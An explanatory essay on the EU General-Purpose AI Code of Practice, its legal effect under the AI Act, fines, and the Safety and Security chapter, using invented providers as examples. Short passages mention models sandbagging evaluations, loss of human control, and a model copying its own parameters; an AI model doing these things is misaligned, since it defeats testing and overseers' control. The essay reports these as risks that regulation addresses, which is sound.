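# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary code inside binding law

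## What is the Code of Practice, and what law does it belong to?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop AI models with many uses, such as the models behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code belongs to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Code is meant to give companies a way to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

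A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the duties in the AI Act. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI must therefore demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission will assess. Only the method of proving compliance is voluntary. The Act states its duties in very general words, and most of the detail about how to meet them is in the Code, so it matters a good deal who writes that detail and how strict it is.

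### Models and their providers

The Act covers more than general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law also bans certain practices, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Those rules depend on a system's purpose, so they are poorly suited to a model with no fixed purpose. Chapter V of the Act deals separately with the model itself.

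The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can go into many products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. A chatbot with its interface is a system, and the trained network underneath is the model.

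"Significant generality" cannot be measured directly, so the European Commission's guidelines add a numerical threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. That amount of computing is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a large dataset, and such a model is small by current standards. The definition may still exclude a narrow model above the threshold or include a versatile one below it. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold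 and another 126 that might be. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for a fee. This includes companies based outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. The Commission counts offering a model through a programming interface, download, cloud service or app as placing it on the market. It also counts internal use that is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

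Many more companies adapt existing models than train them from scratch, and the European Commission does not count most of the adapters as providers. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

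Some general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. Under the Act's definition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

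According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

That number is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, a hundred times the figure for a model to count as general-purpose. A processor that sustained a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second would need about 317 years to reach it, and ten thousand such processors working in parallel would need less than twelve days. Only well-funded developers can therefore afford training runs that reach the threshold. Training computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training ends.

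The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them by arguing. The Commission must also publish and keep current a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

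The threshold can stop matching the definition, because high-impact capabilities are judged against the best models of the day while 10^25 is a fixed quantity. As hardware gets cheaper, more models will exceed the threshold without being near the frontier. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing, so some capable models may stay below it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Until it changes, the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can try to rebut the presumption.

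### What the Act requires

Article 53 sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, simplified here, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over when the AI Office or a national authority asks;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
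- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

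Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Providers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and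 its physical infrastructure.

These rules fit on about a page, and Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, how much risk may remain after mitigation, or what kind of attacker the security measures should withstand. A provider that wants to know in advance whether it complies needs a more detailed document, and for now that document is the Code. Both articles allow providers to "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request). Only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity, which is a stronger legal effect than anything the Code offers.

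### Who supervises

National authorities handle day-to-day enforcement of most of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing, and wherever the Act mentions the Office, it means the Commission. The Commission therefore encourages companies to sign the Code and can later investigate them. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on a model can lodge complaints against its provider.

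The Commission has considerable formal powers. It can demand documents and information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and request that a provider reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Two other bodies have advisory roles, and neither can fine a company. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends its meetings without a vote. The Board gives opinions on how to apply the Act, and together with the Commission it confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission selects the experts on the Scientific Panel, who must be independent of any AI provider. The Panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified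 alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may respond by designating the model as having systemic risk or by evaluating it.

### When the rules apply

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaching them until enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission announced that during the intervening year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them towards full compliance. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into line.

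An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gives businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original schedule, as the National Law Review notes. The AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a notice from a civil-society project.

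### Co-regulation and preemption

The arrangement is co-regulation, in which a law sets the duties and private parties help write the detailed rules for meeting them. It differs from pure self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules without an underlying statute.

Critics of voluntary commitments often worry about preemption, the effect by which such commitments prevent, delay or weaken binding rules that would otherwise come. (American lawyers use the same word for the doctrine by which federal law displaces state law, which is a separate matter.)

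The EU passed the AI Act before anyone drafted the Code, so companies' promises in the Code cannot have preempted the law in the usual, simple way, by giving undecided legislators a reason to wait. But the way others fill in a statute's open terms can also weaken it. If the Code sets a lower standard for "adequate" than the legislators intended, and the Commission then accepts adherence to the Code as sufficient proof of compliance, the binding duty would shrink without any amendment to the Act.

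Under Article 56, in Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission could also have set its own common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. The Code was ready in time and passed its assessment, so the conditions for setting those rules were never met. Whether the public lost anything as a result depends on whether the Commission would have used this power, and on how its rules would have compared with the Code.

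## What does signing the Code change in law?

Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it meets its duties under the AI Act and how the Commission supervises the provider. It does not change the duties themselves or the maximum fine. Article 53(4) of the Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models, and the almost identical Article 55(2) applies to those whose models carry systemic risk. Both let a provider show compliance through a code of practice, a harmonised standard, or some other adequate means.

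### The two paragraphs, clause by clause

Article 53(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a provider "rely on" the Code to show that it meets its duties, but does not oblige the Commission to accept this as proof. Providers may rely on the Code in this way only until a harmonised standard is published. If a standard covered only some of the duties, it is unclear whether providers could still use the Code for the rest.

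The permission covers only the duties in the first paragraph of each article. A provider's duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk comes from Article 52, and its duty to cooperate with the authorities comes from Article 53(3), so signing helps with neither. The public summary of training content is a special case. Holistic AI's *Article 56*, a company's copy of the amended text, lists the summary's level of detail as a subject that codes should cover. The AI Office instead dealt with it in a separate template, which every provider must use whether or not it signs the Code.

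A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the law itself treats the provider as having met the duties that the standard covers. If the standard covered only cybersecurity, for instance, the provider would still have to prove in some other way that it had tested its model properly.

A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This sentence is poorly drafted, because it applies to providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. No such standard exists, so read literally, it would require every signatory to demonstrate alternative means too, which would make the permission to rely on a code pointless. The sentence only makes sense if it applies to providers that do neither. *Article 55*, as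 reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the same "or" in the rule for models with systemic risk.

| Route | What the provider shows | Legal effect | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | That it follows the relevant chapters | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs | Yes |
| A harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers | No, because none exists for these duties |
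| Alternative adequate means | That its own measures satisfy the Act | None in advance; the Commission assesses the measures | Yes |

### Why commentators speak of a presumption

Some descriptions of the Code give it the effect that the Act reserves for standards. According to *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an explainer from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, compliance with the codes would serve as a "presumption of conformity" until more robust standards arrived. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes the same claim without the technical term: EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding requirements.

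Readers can easily mistake the Code's legal effect for that of a standard, because the Act mentions the two in consecutive sentences, both concern the same duties, and the Code fills in until a standard is ready. Lawyers who know EU product rules are also used to official technical documents that carry a presumption of conformity. Reports of the Commission's assessment may have added to the confusion. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, for example, reports the Commission's confirmation that the Code "meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55", although only a provider can meet the requirements that the Code covers.

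The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since addressed the point in recital 41, which states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but they create no rights or duties. Because this one agrees with the wording of Articles 53 and 55, it is hard to argue that codes do grant the presumption, unless the Court of Justice rules that they do.

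### What the difference means in a dispute

Suppose a provider's tests missed a serious weakness in its model, and the Commission suspects that the provider did not use state-of-the-art methods, as Article 55 requires. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond. The Commission therefore has to make a case against any provider, whether or not it has signed the Code, but signing affects the answer the provider can give.

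If a harmonised standard on testing existed, the provider could answer by proving it had met the standard. The Commission would then have to presume that the provider had complied. To go further, it would have to show that the standard did not cover the duty in question, or produce evidence strong enough to overturn the presumption. Authorities can generally rebut such presumptions in EU product law, so even meeting the standard would not make the provider immune.

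If the Commission challenged its testing, a signatory would respond by proving that it had followed the Code's measures on testing, which would probably be good evidence of compliance. But the Commission could accept that evidence and still conclude that the tests fell short of the state of the art, without first having to rebut a presumption of conformity. A provider that followed neither the Code nor a standard would have to explain its own methods and persuade the Commission that they were adequate.

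So the Commission can find a signatory in breach. The simplest case is a signatory that ignores the Code, but even then the breach is a breach of the Act. Article 101 gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
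- failing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

Breaking a promise in the Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. A signatory that dropped one of the Code's measures could still argue that it had met the underlying duty by other means, as non-signatories have to do.

Signing the Code does not make a company's commitments legally binding, though the Act provides a way to do this for some other commitments. The European Union added Articles 75b and 75c to the Act for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, including many that a provider builds on its own model. If a company offers commitments while the Office is investigating such a system, the Office can make them binding by a formal decision and can then fine the company for breaking them.

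The Commission would find it much harder to act against a signatory that had followed the Code faithfully. The Act permits such action, because compliance is ultimately judged against the duty in the Act. But the provider could argue that it had done what the Commission had judged adequate, so any breach was neither deliberate nor negligent. It could also invoke the EU principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who rely on precise assurances from an EU institution. These arguments are strong where the Code prescribes a specific step, but weaker where it leaves a decision to the provider's judgement, because the Commission assessed the Code before the provider made that decision.

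### The adequacy assessment

Providers can rely on the Code only because it passed an official assessment. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Commission concluded that the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The Commission also noted that the AI Board would assess the Code separately, and that the Code would still be monitored and evaluated and might be adapted.

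Article 56(6) sets a fairly narrow test of whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Because the test concerns the Code's text and not whether any company follows it, the assessment does not certify any model or provider.

The original Article 56(6), in the 2024 wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also allowed the Commission to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". The Commission would have done this through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on it. The Act never defined "general validity". The term might have meant only that every authority in the EU had to recognise the Code as a means of proof. It might also have meant that the Code became the standard for all providers, including those that had refused to sign, in which case it would hardly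 have been voluntary.

The Commission appears never to have used its power to approve the Code by an implementing act, and the AI Omnibus has now abolished that power. In recital 41 the legislators reason that a code with such limited legal effect does not strictly need this form of approval. The AI Office and the Board used to assess codes together, but under the amendment the Commission assesses them alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes the result.

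The change cleared up a doubt about whether signatories could rely on the Code. Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code, and under the original text it was possible to argue that only an implementing act counted as approval, which would have left signatories with nothing to rely on. Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment. (It cites Article 54(2) but must mean Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about providers' representatives in the EU.) Signatories are therefore in a more secure position, but the Commission has lost a way of extending the Code to companies that refuse it.

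### The fallback power

The Omnibus did not change Article 56(9), which gives the Commission a fallback power to write common rules. Such rules would have been implementing acts that applied to every provider, including companies that declined to sign the Code. The Commission was never obliged to write them, because the provision uses only the word "may".

It is unclear whether the Commission's power to write common rules has lapsed. The power depended on either no code being finished by 2 August 2025 or the code being found inadequate, and the deadline may not apply to the second condition. The drafters finished the Code in time, after missing an earlier target of 2 May. But Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, so it might later find the Code inadequate and, on one reading, could then write common rules. Critics of the Code could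 press for such a finding, but the Commission would have to declare inadequate a document that it had endorsed and asked companies to sign.

The Commission's only other way to add binding detail without new legislation is to amend, under Article 53, the annexes that set the minimum content of the technical documentation and of the information for companies that build on a model. It has no comparable power over the safety duties in Article 55, which are the most loosely worded and for which the Code supplies the most detail.

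### How far the standards have got

No harmonised standard exists for the duties of general-purpose model providers, and months after the Code came out the Commission had not yet requested one. Following an existing international standard brings no presumption of conformity, because that standard did not come from a Commission request. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* put the adoption of standards at August 2027 or later. Publication alone might not create the presumption, since Recital 117 of the Act, in the copy on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to a standard that the AI Office has also assessed as suitable to cover the relevant obligations.

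The Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems. Standards for those systems are late too, and the legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Code may remain in use for years. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission (2025) commits to reviewing it at least every two years. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. The Commission does not explain what happens to a company that signed the old text but declines a stricter one. Presumably the company could not be held to the new commitments, but the Commission might no longer regard the old ones as adequate.

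### What the Commission offers signatories

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, which should give them more predictability and less administrative work. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take.

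Non-signatories have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis", which compares their measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work. These requests bring legal risk as well as administrative work, since a wrong or incomplete answer to a formal request is itself a ground for a fine.

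The suggested gap analysis extends the Code's influence beyond its signatories. A company that refuses to sign because it finds the measures excessive may still have to explain to the Commission, measure by measure, why it does something else. The Act allows alternatives, and the Commission might well accept the explanation, but the discussion would still start from a Code the company never agreed to.

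The European Commission's pages differ on how far its first-year promise of good faith went. According to its answers on signing, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they do not implement everything at once. On a separate question-and-answer page, the Commission omits "necessarily" and adds that the Office will not reproach such signatories "for violating the AI Act". The second version is considerably more generous because it covers the binding law as well as the voluntary commitments. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 gives signatories a year's grace. Since the Commission could not yet fine anyone, the promise mattered mainly for how the AI Office would treat companies still putting the Code's measures in place.

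Only one of the benefits is in the Act itself. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine, but the natural reading is that they lower it, at least if the provider tried to keep them. The Commission must also take into account commitments that a provider offers under Article 93(3), in talks about a systemic risk after enforcement has begun, so a provider can get this credit without signing the Code.

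### Opting out and withdrawing

A provider can sign part of the Code. Article 56(7) expressly allows providers without systemic-risk models to limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, which the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover. xAI did the opposite and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this, although Article 56(7) does not provide for it. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code only for the duties in that chapter.

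Signatories may withdraw at any time. The Commission has announced no penalty or notice period for withdrawing, and Article 101 provides no fine for it. A company that withdraws must again prove compliance by its own means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. It may also be embarrassed, since the Commission publishes the names of signatories that agree to be named. While no standard exists, the AI Office loses its simplest test of whether the company is meeting its duties.

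### Three invented providers

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a worldwide annual turnover of €40 billion and each release a model with systemic risk in October 2026. Alder has signed the whole Code, Birch has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Cedar, like Meta, has refused to sign. All three owe the same duties under Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission asks each company how it tested its model and how it respects rights holders' notices against data mining. Alder answers both questions by showing that it carried out the measures in the Code. Birch can do the same for testing, but for copyright it has to describe its own policy and explain why the policy is adequate. Cedar has to describe and justify its own measures for everything. If those measures are identical to the Code's, its gap analysis will find no gaps and its task will be fairly easy,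 so signing would mostly change the paperwork.

Now suppose the companies carelessly let their data-collection software ignore rights holders' notices for several months. The Commission could find that all three negligently breached the copyright duty. When it sets the fines, it must take Alder's copyright commitments into account. Birch made commitments only on safety, so it would probably get little or no credit for them in a copyright case, and Cedar made no commitments under the Code. The Commission must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of each breach, which might easily matter more than the signature.

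Each company faces the same maximum fine of €1.2 billion, because three per cent of €40 billion is more than €15 million.

If each company had a turnover of €100 million instead, 3% would be €3 million. The higher figure applies, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, or 15% of a year's turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Omnibus softened a similar rule in Article 99, which covers other infringements, so that "small mid-cap" companies (those that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business) now face whichever limit is lower. It did not make that change to Article 101, so a small developer of a general-purpose model still faces the €15 million limit, whether or not it signs the Code.

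## What do signatories promise to do?

The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one commitment each. The Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, contains ten. Each chapter says near the start that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### Transparency

A signatory must record the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the market. This covers the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, the sources of its training data, and the computing and energy used in training. The European Commission's copy of the Code makes the information compulsory but lets signatories choose whether to use the form. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary from a non-profit that works on AI risk, however,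 describes the form itself as compulsory.

The form marks who may see each item. Companies that want to build on the model receive the items meant for them, but the AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office sends a request. The request must give a legal basis and a purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Some items are also shared in different levels of detail. The AI Office can learn the amount of training computation to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude and companies building on the model don't receive the figure at all.

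If those companies need more information than the form contains, the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. The Code encourages them to publish some of this material but does not require it. Because the form lists each item separately, the AI Office can easily check whether a signatory has met this commitment.

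### Copyright

Signatories must write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it. Most of the detail concerns crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. These crawlers must not get around paywalls. They must skip websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They must also obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists the pages crawlers may visit.

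Rights holders can reserve their works by other machine-readable means, such as metadata attached to an image. Signatories must respect such a method if a standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The methods they must respect beyond robots.txt therefore depend partly on talks in which AI companies also take part. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they respect reservations. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office discussed this requirement with signatories on 17 July 2026.

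Signatories must also take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms of use. They must give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain electronically. The Code requires an answer within "a reasonable time" but doesn't set a number of days.

The crawling commitments cover crawlers that the signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. They do not cover a dataset that an unrelated company scraped and later sold to the signatory, although copyright law still applies to that dataset. A signatory can keep every promise in this chapter and still lose a copyright case, because the chapter concerns only the Act's requirement to have a copyright policy.

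### The Framework and its vocabulary

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is much longer. Its ten commitments are built around a cycle in which the signatory identifies the systemic risks its model poses, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must complete the full cycle before releasing a model, and repeat it if something later undermines its conclusions. Between full cycles, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses.

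The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best method at the time, so the companies set that standard together. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Most of the testing measures require at least the state of the art, so a company cannot justify its methods simply by pointing to what its competitors do. But the Code does not name anyone to decide what counts as state of the art, so the signatory makes that judgement, records its reasons and shows them to the AI Office if asked.

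Commitment 1 is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The Framework must explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. After releasing a model, the company reviews the Framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it.

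The Code sets the Framework's deadlines. Suppose that on 1 June 2026 Alder, the invented company that has signed the whole Code, decides to extend a training run and realises that its new model will cross the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. Under the Act it has until 15 June to notify the Commission, and it does so on the last day. The Code then gives it four weeks, until 13 July, to confirm a Framework. The Framework must also be ready two weeks before release, but Alder plans to release the model on 20 October, so the July date comes first. "Confirmed" means only that Alder's own management has approved the Framework. If that happens on 13 July, Alder must give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 20 July, five business days later.

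### Which risks count

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically;
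- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory cannot leave out any of the four specified risks because it considers the risk remote. It must also look for other risks within five broad types, which the Code's Safety and Security chapter takes from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, the concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. The signatory lists the risks it finds, considers how quickly each harm could spread and how reversible it would be, and largely decides for itself which are systemic.

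For every risk it identifies, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

### Testing the model

The analysis combines tests of the model with other evidence, such as research literature and records of past incidents. The company uses both to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. It can express the estimate as a probability and a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate", so two companies could both comply and still produce estimates that are not comparable.

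The rules on how to run the tests are stricter. A model can look safer than it is because the testers gave up early, or because it performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model would. They need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and enough computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks. The Code gives that figure only as an example, but a company that allowed three days would be expected to explain why.

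### Outside evaluators

A signatory must run its own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks during the full assessment before release. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company for its finances, operations or management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company chooses the evaluator, but must explain its choice to the AI Office and share any available report, as far as confidentiality allows.

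Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside testing if it looked early enough and failed to find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For instance, Alder could advertise publicly from 3 to 28 August 2026, which is 20 business days, the search length the Code gives as an example. If it found an evaluator, testing could run from 7 September to 2 October. Alder could still release the model on 20 October if it found nobody.

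A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise materially different scenarios of harm. This helps with smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, but is of little use when the new model is clearly more capable than any model the company knows well enough to use as a reference. The choice of reference is the weak point, because a model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as one even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

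After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. That limit is easy to check, but the company decides how many evaluators are adequate and publishes its own criteria for choosing among applicants.

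### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code's most demanding promise, in Commitment 4, is to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, and reduce the risk before going ahead.

Each company sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code does not specify a level of risk that is too high. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers would not be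 suitable.

Suppose Alder measures biological risk by asking people without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen with the model's help. It sets its top tier at the point where half of them succeed, while a competitor sets the same tier at three quarters. Both tiers are measurable, and the Code contains no number that would rule out either. The AI Office can check that each company has defined tiers, justified them and followed its own rules. To object to the tiers themselves, it would have to argue that they are not "appropriate" or that the company has failed to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires.

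A company's Framework may contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which covers what the company might do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The rationale is that releasing another dangerous model adds little risk when one is already available. Such a clause would let a company lower its standard to match that of its least careful competitor. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories at the July 2026 meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

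### Safeguards and the Security Goal

The chapter treats safety and security separately. Safety mitigations limit the harm a model can do in use. The Code's examples include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and releasing it gradually to vetted users. None of these is compulsory, but the safeguards a company chooses must be appropriate and hold up well enough when people deliberately try to defeat them.

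Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. Each company defines a Security Goal, which lists the attackers it intends to withstand. The Code requires this list to include hostile insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with strong cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The goal must also include "other expected threat actors", but the company judges whether to expect an attack by a foreign government.

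The definition of insiders includes AI models, since a model might copy its own parameters to another computer. Signatories must therefore run models in isolated environments. They must also do background checks on staff who could access the parameters. Other listed measures include multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the parameters, and a review of access rights at least every six months. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

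These security commitments do not apply to a model if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one. They also end once the company publishes the model's own parameters or securely deletes them.

### The Model Report

The company must write a Model Report that describes how a particular model works and how the company expects people to use it, gives the test results, and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also state what would invalidate that explanation. The AI Office receives at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it does not have to rely only on the company's summary.

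The report is due when the model goes on the market, on 20 October. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can send an interim version by that date and the full report up to 15 business days later, which would be 10 November if no public holidays intervene. The interim version must explain why Alder went ahead and describe any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and may receive the full evidence three weeks after the public starts using the model.

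For its most capable models, a signatory normally updates the report at least every six months, so Alder's next update would be due by 20 April 2027. If Alder deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its case that the model is safe, it must reassess the risks and complete a new report before releasing the change.

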